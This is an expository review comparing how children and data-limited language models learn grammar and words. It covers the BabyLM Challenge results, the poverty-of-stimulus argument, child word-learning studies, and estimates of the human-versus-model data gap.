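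Researchers mostly test such models with minimal pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike", an example from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Chen and Jumelet used minimal pairs to test such models in 101 languages.

A model that predicts the next word calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each word. "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike" start with the same word, so that word doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose that after "Mary" the model gives "likes" a probability of 0.02 and "like" 0.001, and that in both sentences it gives "her" 0.1 and "bike" 0.01. The grammatical sentence then gets 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00002, and the ungrammatical one gets 0.000001. The model passes because the grammatical sentence has the higher probability, and it would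 pass even if the difference were slight.

Masked language models, such as Google's BERT, learn by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. Researchers score a sentence with such a model by hiding each word in turn and multiplying the probabilities it gives to the hidden words.

The standard English collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, which a program generated from templates. The sets cover 12 areas of grammar, including agreement, irregular forms and the limits on forming questions. Twenty paid participants each judged five pairs from every set. Their individual judgements matched the expected answer about 89 percent of the time, and their pooled judgements matched it 96 percent.

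Linguists disagree about how to interpret a good score. Evelina Leivada and colleagues objected in 2024 that the models have an easier task than people, who can reject an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a grammatical one beside it. But Jennifer Hu and colleagues argued in 2026 that a sentence's probability depends mostly on its meaning. "Mary likes her anvil", for example, is improbable but grammatical. Comparing two sentences with the same meaning removes most of this effect.

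### Which abilities need more text

Two early studies, by van Schijndel and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2021), found that networks trained on only as many words as a child hears did poorly on tests of human-like grammar and meaning, as Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues note in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023).

Zhang and colleagues used small versions of RoBERTa, a masked model from Facebook. The version trained on 1 million words scored 59 percent on BLiMP, the one trained on 10 million scored 73, and the one trained on 100 million scored 80. The first tenfold increase in text added 14 points and the second only 7. Bazin and colleagues later also found that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words, and that areas of grammar still weak at that point mostly stay weak at 100 million.

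Other abilities need much more text. One is a preference for grammatical rules over superficial ones, which a test called MSGS measures. Researchers fine-tune a model to sort sentences into two groups, using examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. "The big dog barked" might belong to the first group and "A dog barked" to the second, so the rule could concern either adjectives or the word "the". The researchers then check where the model puts "A big dog barked". A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the superficial one. Models like RoBERTa needed over a billion words of pretraining to score above zero overall, according to earlier work that Warstadt and colleagues cite.

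### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on little text, has run every year since 2023. Its organisers base the word limits on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech not addressed to them. That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million for the main track, called Strict. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million words, about as many as a child hears in the first two to five years.

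The organisers also supply a collection of text, though since 2024 entrants may use their own. These are the collection's contents in millions of words, as reported by Warstadt and colleagues and in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024).

| Source | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with young children | 4 | 29 |
| Other conversations | 9 | 9 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31 | 20 |
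| Subtitles of educational videos | 10 | none |
| Children's books | 9 | 26 |
| Other books | 9 | none |
| Wikipedia | 10 | none |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 15 | 15 |

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that an analysis found racist and sexualised sentences in the collection, and a higher share of toxic sentences than in BERT's training text. The organisers therefore removed toxic material for 2026.

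Besides BLiMP, the evaluation includes a supplementary test about dialogue and questions. For instance, the reply to a question beginning "Can I" should start with "you" rather than "I". Entrants also fine-tune their models for GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the first two rounds, the organisers removed test items containing words that rarely or never appeared in the training text, so low scores don't simply reflect unfamiliar vocabulary.

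In 2023 and 2024 the organisers limited the number of words in the training text but let entrants make as many passes over it as they liked. They defended this by citing evidence that people replay memories of their experiences. In 2025 they capped the total, counting repeats, at 1 billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small, which usually means ten passes. They had concluded that hundreds of repetitions were implausible for a child, and that unlimited passes favoured teams with more computers.

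### Results without a limit on passes

Thirty-one teams submitted 162 models in 2023. ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both tracks. The organisers compared the entries with ordinary models they had trained themselves, of which OPT did best. They also compared them with two models trained on far more text, the full version of RoBERTa and Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

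| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 77% | 78% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| OPT | 100 million words | 75% | 68% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 67% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| OPT | 10 million words | 63% | 53% | 62% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa | Its full training text | 87% | 76% | 79% | 0.24 | 0.70 |
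| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 75% | 84% | 0.26 | 0.71 |

Warstadt and colleagues wrote that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The total scores support this only because of MSGS, which made up a fifth of the total. ELC-BERT's total was only 0.03 higher than Llama 2's, and its 0.21 lead on MSGS added 0.04. Bazin and colleagues report much lower MSGS scores for ELC-BERT, 0.10 when trained on 100 million words and −0.01 when trained on 10 million. With either score, ELC-BERT would have finished behind Llama 2.

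The BLiMP result doesn't depend on MSGS and is remarkable on its own. ELC-BERT did as well as Llama 2 with less than a ten-thousandth of the text, so most of Llama 2's training text evidently added nothing to its BLiMP score. The extra text probably helped more on GLUE, where Llama 2 led by 6 points even though it was only prompted and ELC-BERT was fine-tuned for each task.

However, Charpentier and Samuel trained ELC-BERT on the same text many times, with over 450 passes through the 100 million words and over 2,000 through the 10 million, compared with 20 for OPT. Counting repeats, ELC-BERT processed about as much text as the original BERT, from a collection about 3 percent as large.

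The same two researchers won both tracks again in 2024 with GPT-BERT. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 86.1 percent on BLiMP, 2.5 points below the individual human score. Trained on 10 million, it scored 81.2 percent. Only a third of its training text came from the organisers' collection. Another third was educational web pages, and the rest came from Cosmopedia, a set of texts written by a language model.

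That year's hidden test covered everyday knowledge of physical objects and social situations, and the organisers revealed it only two weeks before the deadline. GPT-BERT scored highest, at 58.4 percent, and most entries were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggested that 100 million words of this kind may not contain the knowledge, or that existing designs learn grammar more easily than such knowledge. They also found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher.

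### Results with ten passes

BLiMP scores were lower after the cap on passes over the training data took effect. The table gives the scores of the models that won on language tasks, as reported by Warstadt and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues, and Bazin and colleagues.

| Round | Limit on passes | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | 80% (ELC-BERT) | 85% (ELC-BERT) |
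| 2024 | None | 81% (GPT-BERT) | 86% (GPT-BERT) |
| 2025 | About ten | 71% (AMLM-Hard Decay) | 77% (Simple Diffusion) |

The cap is probably the main reason for the drop, although the winners also differed in design and in the text they used. In 2025 the organisers trained several versions of GPT-BERT under the new rules, and the best averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the Strict track, compared with 58.4 for the winning entry. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the best version of GPT-BERT 58.3 to 57.3.

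That round also gave separate awards for human-likeness to the models whose predictions best matched people's behaviour, such as how long readers spend on each word and how people inflect invented adjectives. The best models on language tasks were not always the most human-like. AMLM-Hard Decay, the Strict-Small winner on language tasks, scored only 8.4 for human-likeness. The human-likeness winner scored 31.5 but did about 5 points worse on the language tasks.

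The 2026 round added a track for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese together. Its workshop was scheduled for October 28 in Budapest, according to ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop*. The standings below come from entrants' own papers and are provisional.

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard was 80.75 percent on May 6, two months before the deadline. That is higher than the 2025 winner's score but lower than GPT-BERT's in 2024. On July 21, the organisers' models trained on 10 million words scored 71.7 percent for GPT-BERT and 65.2 percent for GPT-2, a next-word model. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes an entry that scored 71.2 percent with 12 million parameters, about two-fifths as many as the organisers' GPT-BERT. Models were still weak on everyday knowledge, and the highest Strict track score on that test was 59.5 percent when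 *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared in September.

In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) reported first place in the multilingual track at the time of submission, 11 points above their baseline. They had a large language model summarise the organisers' English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. They also enlarged their own model and split its input into single characters instead of longer tokens. Their model stayed within the word limit, but the large language model that prepared its text had presumably been trained on far more words than any child hears.

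### How the winning designs differ from a standard model

The organisers trained their own 2025 models on the same text with the same limit on passes, so the scores are comparable. GPT-2 averaged 49.1 on the language tasks with 10 million words and 55.4 with 100 million. The best versions of GPT-BERT averaged 57.3 with 10 million words and 63.0 with 100 million. GPT-BERT therefore did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. GPT-2 was a deliberately simple baseline, so better settings might have closed part of the gap, as they did for neural translation in Sennrich and Zhang's experiments.

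Both winning designs build on LTG-BERT, a masked model that combines several earlier improvements to the transformer:

- It handles what a word is and where it stands separately when it decides which other words are relevant, where a standard transformer mixes the two from the start. This presumably makes it easier to learn a pattern of word order once and apply it to many words.
- It has gates inside each layer that control how much of each signal passes through.
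- It rescales the signals between layers more often and starts from more carefully chosen random parameters, both of which are meant to keep training stable.

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that the next layer takes as input, so every earlier layer counts equally. ELC-BERT instead learns how much weight each layer should give each earlier one. This change may have mattered little, since later work by several of the organisers found that LTG-BERT could do about as well without it.

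GPT-BERT mainly changed what the network has to predict. A next-word model learns to predict every word in a sentence, but only from the words before it, while a masked model uses the words on both sides but learns to predict only the hidden words, usually a small fraction. Charpentier and Samuel combined the two by shifting the masked prediction back one position. In "Mary likes her bike", a next-word model predicts "her" at the position of "likes", while BERT predicts a hidden "her" at its own position. GPT-BERT makes both predictions at the position of "likes", so one network can train on both tasks with the same parameters. A mixture of one part next-word prediction to seven parts masking worked well.

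Masking probably helps most when a network trains many times on a small amount of text. Each pass can hide different words, so the network has new predictions to learn from in the same sentence, whereas a next-word model has the same words to predict every time. The two language-task winners of 2025 also relied on hiding words. AMLM-Hard Decay hid words more often when they were hard for the model to predict, and Simple Diffusion was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden.

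These designs are not reliably better. The organisers' own LTG-BERT scored only 69.2 percent on BLiMP with 100 million words in 2024, after unstable training, and entries based on it varied more than those based on any other design. Bazin and colleagues point out that these designs are also flawed as models of a child, because people produce sentences as well as judging them, and a purely masked model isn't made to produce them.

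### Ordered lessons and pictures

Many entrants tried to imitate childhood more directly by putting simple text before harder text, which is called curriculum learning. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams ordered their text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or some other measure of difficulty. Most got no consistent improvement. One team tested a wide range of orderings with careful controls and found that none helped across the tests. Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2024 and 2025, and again they did not produce the best models. Orderings based on how each text affects the model's predictions have done better, though they bear little resemblance to what parents do.

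Building in ideas from linguistics didn't help either. Mueller and colleagues estimated that entries in the 2024 round that used such ideas scored 7.3 points lower on average, after allowing for the other methods each entry used.

Children see much of what they hear about, so pictures might help models learn language too. In 2024 the organisers supplied 2.9 million captioned images, but none of the eight models submitted beat the baselines, and the organisers gave no prize. The single entry in 2025 didn't beat the baselines either. The organisers have since dropped the separate track for pictures, along with one in which a larger model taught a smaller one. Entries in that teaching track never outperformed those in the Strict track. The failure with pictures is better evidence about current methods for combining images and text than about how children learn. Even so, blind children learn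 language largely without trouble, so pictures may not be what the models were missing.

### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

How networks learn grammar matters to a much older dispute. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children's experience of language is too thin to explain what they come to know. In outline, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus goes:

1. The sentences that a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars.
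2. Children nevertheless settle on grammars with the same complex rules.
3. A learner that had only statistics about those sentences, and no information about which sentences are impossible, could not single out these rules.
4. Children must therefore start with innate limits on the grammars they consider, which Chomsky called Universal Grammar.

English yes-or-no questions are the usual example. To turn "Mary does like her bike" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. The rule might be to move the first auxiliary verb or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. In simple sentences, both rules give the same result, but they differ for "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike". The main-clause rule gives "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Children learn the main-clause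 rule, although they seldom hear questions for which the two rules give different results.

Steven Piantadosi and others have argued that language models refute Chomsky, because they master syntax without built-in constraints specific to language. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition can reply that no child reads trillions of words, so these models are no evidence against the third step. A model trained on only as many words as a child hears is a much fairer test. Bazin and colleagues review three studies that tried this.

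Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network and a transformer on 9.6 million words of conversation with children, then tested which rule they used to form questions. Both had mostly learned the wrong rule. The transformer favoured the correct main-clause rule in 26 percent of cases and the recurrent network in 15 percent.

Lan and colleagues (2024) tested the same networks on a harder kind of question. English allows "Which article did you file without reading?", where "article" is the object of both verbs, but not "Which article did you file the report without reading?" The transformer ranked the grammatical sentence higher in 31 percent of such pairs and the recurrent network did so in 49 percent. Guessing would be right in 50 percent. In a related test with "and", as in "Which article did you file and read?", the transformer scored 69 percent and the recurrent network 21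 percent.

Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,500 minimal pairs about constructions that appear in arguments of this kind, such as the contraction "wanna", which is fine in "Who do you wanna see?" but odd in "Who do you wanna come?" They trained GPT-2 models on Wikipedia and on a collection made up largely of speech.

| Training text | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
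| Mostly speech, some of it to children | 65% | 64% | 69% |
| Wikipedia | 49% | 58% | 57% |

On forming questions, the models did hardly better than chance with 10 million words and failed in much the same way with 50 million. At least within the range that a child hears, more data of the same kind did not fix the failure, as Marcus's most serious claim predicts.

The results favour Chomsky's side more than its opponents admit when they cite models trained on trillions of words. General-purpose networks trained on as many words as a child hears did worst on the constructions that his followers had picked out in advance. But the results do not establish the fourth step. All three studies used recurrent networks or ordinary next-word transformers, and masked models have scored considerably higher on BLiMP with the same amount of training text. A network's failure shows only that its own biases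 are unsuitable, and the right ones need not be specific to language. Children may get help from a general preference for nested structure, or from knowing what a speaker means. Bazin and colleagues conclude that work on current models has shown neither that syntax is learnable without biases specific to language nor that it is unlearnable without them.

### How child-like the training is

Bazin and colleagues also question whether these experiments reproduce a child's situation at all. Researchers have not agreed on what a realistic collection of text would contain. Transcribed speech makes up all of the training text in some studies but only about a fifth of GPT-BERT's. AMLM-Hard Decay's training text included no speech addressed to children.

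The kind of text seems to matter little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61 percent on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, and the two also tied on a similar test limited to words that children hear. Bazin and colleagues infer that the models and children learn in different ways, since a good model of a child ought to respond to child-like input. That inference is uncertain. Children of the Tsimane, a people in the Bolivian Amazon, hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn their language, so children may not depend on it much either. Yang and colleagues also got a different result, with models trained mostly on speech doing clearly better than those trained on Wikipedia.

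Repetition is a more serious difference. A child hears most sentences once, while the current rules still let a model read each of its 100 million words ten times. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process syntax like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. The models also read text already divided into words, whereas an infant has to work out from sound where words begin and end. But a child has advantages too, because it can see what people are pointing at and can ask for things and get an answer.

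Bazin and colleagues and the organisers disagree less about the scores than their summaries suggest. Warstadt and colleagues reported after the first round that no entry had reached the human level, though they expected one to do so within a few years. Three rounds later, none of the entries known so far had reached it, and the best under the cap on passes were further away than the best in 2024. The gap on BLiMP is modest, and Llama 2 had one too, so more text does not automatically close it. The models are still much weaker on Yang and colleagues' constructions, and as many words as a child hears have not been enough for the designs tested.

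## Learning words: children and language models compared

Tests such as BLiMP mostly measure grammar at the end of training. Vocabulary shows more of how learning proceeds, because researchers can follow single words over months in a child and over millions of words of text in a model. Children say few words at first and then add new ones faster and faster. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) found that language models, unlike children, do not get better at learning words as they go.

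### The vocabularies of 1,841 children

The measurements come from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, checklists on which parents mark which of several hundred common words their child says. Frank used five collections of these checklists, three from English-speaking American families, one from Norway and one from Japan. The children were 8 to 36 months old, and each had at least three completed checklists. More than one was needed because a large vocabulary at 20 months could mean either that a child had learned efficiently from the start or that the child had sped up.

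Faster vocabulary growth doesn't prove that a child is getting better at learning. In what researchers call an accumulator model, each word is a bucket, and each time the child hears the word, a drop falls into it. The child learns the word when the bucket is full. If many buckets are of similar size, they fill at around the same time and vocabulary shoots up, even though the drops have stayed the same. Frank wanted to know whether the drops get bigger, so that an older child learns more from each hearing. The model is

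log(p / (1 − p)) = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + log(H) − δ

where p is the probability that a child says a given word, and p / (1 − p) is therefore the odds. The child's age in months is t, ξ is the child's learning efficiency at 18 months, and δ is the difficulty of the word. H is a constant, the number of hours a child is awake in a month. The odds grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ.

If κ is 1, doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates for the five collections ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, and at 13.3 by about 10,000. This is what happens to a word that a child has a 1 percent chance of saying at 12 months:

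| Age | Chance if κ is 1 | Chance if κ is 10.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1% | 1% |
| 15 months | 1.2% | 10% |
| 18 months | 1.5% | 43% |
| 24 months | 2% | 94% |

Age is used here as a proxy for how many words a child has heard. Frank estimated that children hear about 561,000 words a month, and found little or no change in that rate with age in four sets of home recordings. A two-year-old has therefore heard roughly twice as many words as a one-year-old.

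A version of the model with κ fixed at 1 fitted the checklists much worse. It implied that half of children would not say some of the English words until age 21. When Frank had five earlier checklists for a Norwegian child, allowing for acceleration also improved the prediction of the next one in 92 percent of cases.

Children also seemed to learn later words after hearing them fewer times. In Frank's example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Estimates based on how often each word occurs in speech to children showed this decline for nouns, verbs and function words.

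### The same measurement in GPT-2

Frank trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 on transcripts of conversations with English-speaking children. The full set had 24 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age three.

Frank took 609 words from the checklists and measured the model's loss on each in conversations it wasn't trained on. The loss on a word usually falls along an S-shaped curve during training. The fraction of this fall completed so far stands in for the probability that a child says the word, and the steepness of the curve gives a value of κ.

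Some of the measurements came from different points in the training of one model, which went through the same 24 million words 20 times. A child hears new speech every day, so Frank also trained 180 separate models on between 0.5 million and 24 million words each. In both cases, κ was close to 1. It was also close to 1 in published results for four kinds of network trained on books and Wikipedia, so neither GPT-2's design nor the transcripts explain the result.

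More text still helps when κ is 1. Each doubling of the text removed about 20 percent of the loss that more text could still remove, which is the steady decline described by Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. By a similar measure, children's returns grew as they gained experience. The S shape of the curve accounts for some of that growth, but the growth was well beyond what the shape alone could produce.

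### Why children might speed up

Children's memory and general ability to learn improve greatly in their first three years, so an older child may need to hear a word fewer times to remember it. Children also get faster at understanding speech. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Zettersten and colleagues (2026) analysed data from many studies and found that word recognition improves continuously from infancy to age five and is strongly linked to early vocabulary. A child who quickly recognises the familiar words in a sentence can presumably give more attention to the unfamiliar one.

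Another explanation is that children learn to learn, so each word they learn makes others easier to work out. Suppose a child who knows the word "cup" sees a cup and a whisk, and someone asks for "the whisk". The child can guess which object it is by assuming that different words have different meanings, as the adults did with Lake, Linzen and Baroni's invented language. Grammar helps too, because the position of a new word in a sentence shows whether it names a thing or an action.

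Frank doubts that simple changes in the amount or order of speech are responsible. Parents do not usually adjust their language closely to a child's level, and putting simpler text first has not helped language models, including those in the BabyLM Challenge. Richer conversation with older children might still play a part.

Standard networks do not mature, and they seem to develop in-context learning only after training on far more text than a child hears. But if children's word learning speeds up mainly because they learn how to learn, a different training method might produce the same acceleration in networks. Frank cites work suggesting that meta-learning can enable language models to learn words rapidly, much as it enabled Lake and Baroni's network to use new words from a few examples.

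### Whether the two values of κ are comparable

The evidence for acceleration comes from a statistical fit. Nobody has, for example, changed how fast a group of children process speech and measured the effect on κ. Parents also report only the words a child says, so a child who becomes more talkative may appear to be learning faster.

Frank originally estimated κ by child for children and by word for models. As a check, Frank fitted the curve used for the models to the share of children who said each word at each age. The typical κ was 6.3 to 10.2 for children, depending on the collection, and 1.16 for the models. Averaging over children who learn a word at different ages makes the curve less steep, and correcting for this raised the children's values to between 10.4 and 13.8.

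The curves still measure different things. A parent gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas a model's loss falls gradually. A yes-or-no measure can change abruptly even when learning is steady. Suppose a child starts to say a word after ten useful hearings, which come at random and all count equally. When the average number of hearings rises from five to ten, the chance that the child has reached ten rises from 3 to 54 percent. The odds increase 36-fold, which corresponds to a κ of about 5, even though the child has not become better at learning.

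Part of the gap between children and models may therefore come from the kind of measurement used. The drop in how many times children need to hear each new word is more direct evidence that their learning speeds up. But this evidence may be biased too, because a checklist for toddlers is unlikely to include rare words that take many hearings to learn. Frank's result is strong evidence that children and models learn words differently, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

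### Training on the speech of twenty families

The transcripts in Frank's experiment came from many different studies, so no child had heard that mixture of speech. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead trained models on recordings from 20 English-speaking families whose young children wore cameras at home. The largest set of transcripts from one family contained about 726,000 tokens. The transcripts from all 20 families totaled 2.8 million tokens, only about as much speech as one child hears in five months at the rate Frank estimated.

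They tested grammar with Zorro, a set of minimal pairs made from simple words. They tested world knowledge by having the models judge which of two continuations was more plausible in a given situation. They removed test items containing any word that never occurred in the recordings. Guessing would score 50 percent on both tests.

| Training text | Grammar, GPT-2 | Grammar, GPT-BERT | World knowledge, GPT-2 | World knowledge, GPT-BERT |
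|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, on average (142,000 tokens) | 55.2% | 57.8% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| The largest family (726,000 tokens) | 58.1% | 59.1% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) | 67.1% | 67.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

The models' grammar improved even with these small amounts of text, but their world knowledge did not. GPT-BERT, which did much better than GPT-2 in the BabyLM Challenge, had no advantage when both models trained on all the recordings. Combining text from several families didn't clearly help either. With about 730,000 tokens from 2, 5, 10 or 20 families, GPT-2 scored between 56.6 and 59.6 percent on grammar, much the same as with the largest family alone.

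Models learned a little about word meanings. The correlation between GPT-2's and people's ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 with the average family's data to 0.15 with data from all 20 families. Scores stayed near 50 percent on another test of meaning, which checked whether a model would apply a category's known properties to an invented member.

Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of conversations between children and adults that GPT-4 had invented. These models improved more on meaning and world knowledge as the amount of text grew. The content may matter as well as the amount, since parents have little reason to tell a child that a dropped cup will fall. GPT-4 had learned such facts from its own, far larger training text.

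The mix of words and the way conversations went, as well as the amount of text, affected how well models did with each family's speech. The features that helped were broadly similar to those that psychologists associate with good language input for children. The probabilities that the models gave to words were also related to when children learned them. Speech that suits a child may therefore also suit a model, but too little was recorded to test how much a model could learn from it.

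### Learning what words refer to from one child's camera

A transcript leaves out what the child could see. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. That is about 1 percent of the child's waking hours. The video provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

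They trained two networks together. One turned a frame into a list of numbers, and the other did the same for an utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less alike if they did not. If people often said "ball" when a ball was in view, the numbers for "ball" would come to resemble those for pictures of balls. The image network had already been trained, without words, on this child's video and nothing else.

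To test the system, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, and it chose the picture whose numbers best matched the word. They used frames from the child's video for 22 words and photographs of single objects on a white background for 64 words. For comparison, they tested CLIP, an OpenAI system trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

| System | Frames from the child's video | Objects on a white background |
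|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with frames and utterances mismatched | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The score with mismatched pairs shows that the system learned words from what was in view when people said them. It learned many of the 22 words from ten to a hundred natural examples each, but Vong and colleagues estimated that one directly labelled picture was worth at least seven examples from ordinary speech.

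The child-trained system scored close to CLIP on video frames of the child's own surroundings, even though CLIP understood the words much better. CLIP recognised almost every object in photographs with a white background, so its low score on the video frames suggests that many of them were ambiguous. A single frame may show a floor, a hand and a toy, and any of the three words could describe it. The photographs therefore show the value of CLIP's extra data more clearly.

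Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that current models get more input than they need to make meaningful generalisations. The system recognised some objects in photographs quite unlike the child's video, so it generalised to some extent. But it learned only a limited amount about what most words refer to from 61 hours of video.

Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, tested whether more recordings would help. They used software to transcribe over 500 hours of video from three children, including the one in the earlier study. A system trained on the original set of videos with these transcripts scored 56.9 percent on the 22 words. Adding the rest of that child's recordings gave the system about 3.5 times as many training examples as in 2024 and raised the score to 63.2 percent. The gain was modest, but the score was already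 near CLIP's 66.7 percent, so this test had little room to show improvement.

The first result also held for the other two children's recordings. On a new test with 41 words, the best systems scored 51, 49 and 43 percent, depending on which child's video they had trained on. In the recordings that gave the lowest score, parents often talked about things that were not in view. More elaborate language networks made no consistent difference. On objects against a white background, systems trained on the first child's full recordings still scored only 36 to 37 percent, so more video from the same home did little to help them apply the words more widely.

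### Learning words from sound, with daily replay

All these experiments used transcripts already divided into words. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks could instead find the words in continuous sound, using what eight American children had heard at home. The study appeared as a preprint in March and in *Science* in November.

The team had recorded the homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of the children's first 1,000 days. This gave 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech near each child, or about 6 to 27 million words. To remove noise and overlapping voices, software transcribed the speech and then read it out in clear synthetic voices. The researchers trained a separate system for each child, starting from random parameters:

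1. An encoder receives the speech in the order in which the child heard it and sorts each 20-millisecond slice into one of 512 kinds of sound.
2. A decoder learns to predict which kind of sound comes next.
3. At the end of each simulated day, the system trains again on speech from that day and earlier ones, with recent days more likely to come up.
4. A word counts as learned once the decoder has confidently predicted at least 90 percent of its length on at least 15 occasions.

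Without replay, the third step, the system hardly learned. One child, whom the researchers call Coral, heard about 10 million words a year, but the system trained on that speech learned no words from a single pass. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, a news report on the published study, also says the system had learned no words by Coral's simulated second birthday. With up to five exposures a day, including the original one, the system still learned poorly. About 25 to 30 exposures were enough, and more added little.

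With replay, Coral's system learned nearly all of the 649 checklist words by a simulated age of 24 months, and thousands of words in total. Its encoder also learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 English speech sounds. Replay added no new speech, so the system had failed without it because the network extracted too little from one pass, not because the recordings contained too little information. With 25 exposures a day, Coral's 10 million words a year became about 250 million words of training.

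But replay could not make up for large gaps in the recordings. Coral's system learned none of the 649 checklist words with 10 percent of the daily speech, 80 with 30 percent, and about nine-tenths as many with 70 percent as with the full amount. Learning rare words took more speech, and with half of the daily speech the system's total vocabulary was only 19 percent as large as with the full amount.

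The idea for replay came from evidence that the brain reactivates recent experiences during sleep. This makes some repetition plausible but does not show that an infant replays each day's speech 25 times.

Raviv and colleagues report that the systems reached each stage of vocabulary growth within an average of 22 days of the children. This match is less impressive because the researchers had adjusted each system to its child. They chose the amount of replay that gave the best match, and set other parts of the training using the ages at which the child understood 50 words and half the words on the checklist. Antipov reports that, with identical settings, the systems learned at almost the same pace as each other, although the children learned at different paces. For three of the children, the researchers had too few recordings, so they extrapolated the end of the system's growth curve.

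These systems recognise the sound patterns of words but not their meanings, since they are never shown objects such as a ball or a cup. Their vocabularies nevertheless grew steeply, as children's do, which seems to conflict with Frank's finding that models' word learning does not accelerate. Counting a word as learned only after 15 successful predictions could account for some of the steepness, just as a parent's yes-or-no answer about whether a child knows a word can. The researchers also made the decoder learn faster from a chosen age, which gave the network a form of the maturation that ordinary language models lack.

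## Is the human advantage really a million-fold?

The experiments on grammar and word learning compared children and models on one skill at a time. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead compared all the language a person meets by adulthood with all the text used to train a leading model, and called the result "close to a million fold difference".

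### Lifetime word counts

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake for 16 hours a day would take in about 210 million words by the age of 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio of a model's training text to a person's is therefore 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion, and it reaches a million only at 200 trillion. For Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 75,000. Patel treats words and tokens as the same unit, but English text has about four tokens for every three words, so the true ratios are roughly a quarter lower.

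Other estimates of human exposure vary more than this. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites 30 to 400 million words by age 20. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) gives 10 to 100 million by adolescence. The ratios in the table are calculated from the word counts.

| Source | Words | By age | Ratio at 10 trillion tokens | Ratio at 100 trillion tokens |
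|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saldaña Ulloa | 10 to 100 million | Adolescence | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 to 10 million |
| Xie and Alanwar | 30 to 400 million | 20 | 25,000 to 330,000 | 250,000 to 3.3 million |
| Patel | 200 million | Adulthood | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| *Once Upon a Time* | 100 million to 1 billion | 13 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |

Patel's hourly rate is plausible for someone who reads. Frank's estimate for young children is only 6.7 million words a year. But adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to Xie and Alanwar, so an hour of reading a day would add 5.2 million words and bring the total close to Patel's.

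A million is therefore at the high end of a wide range, and a figure between 50,000 and 500,000 is a better summary. Saldaña Ulloa recommends treating any such comparison as illustrative, because web text differs from the speech children hear, and people also learn by seeing, touching and talking with others.

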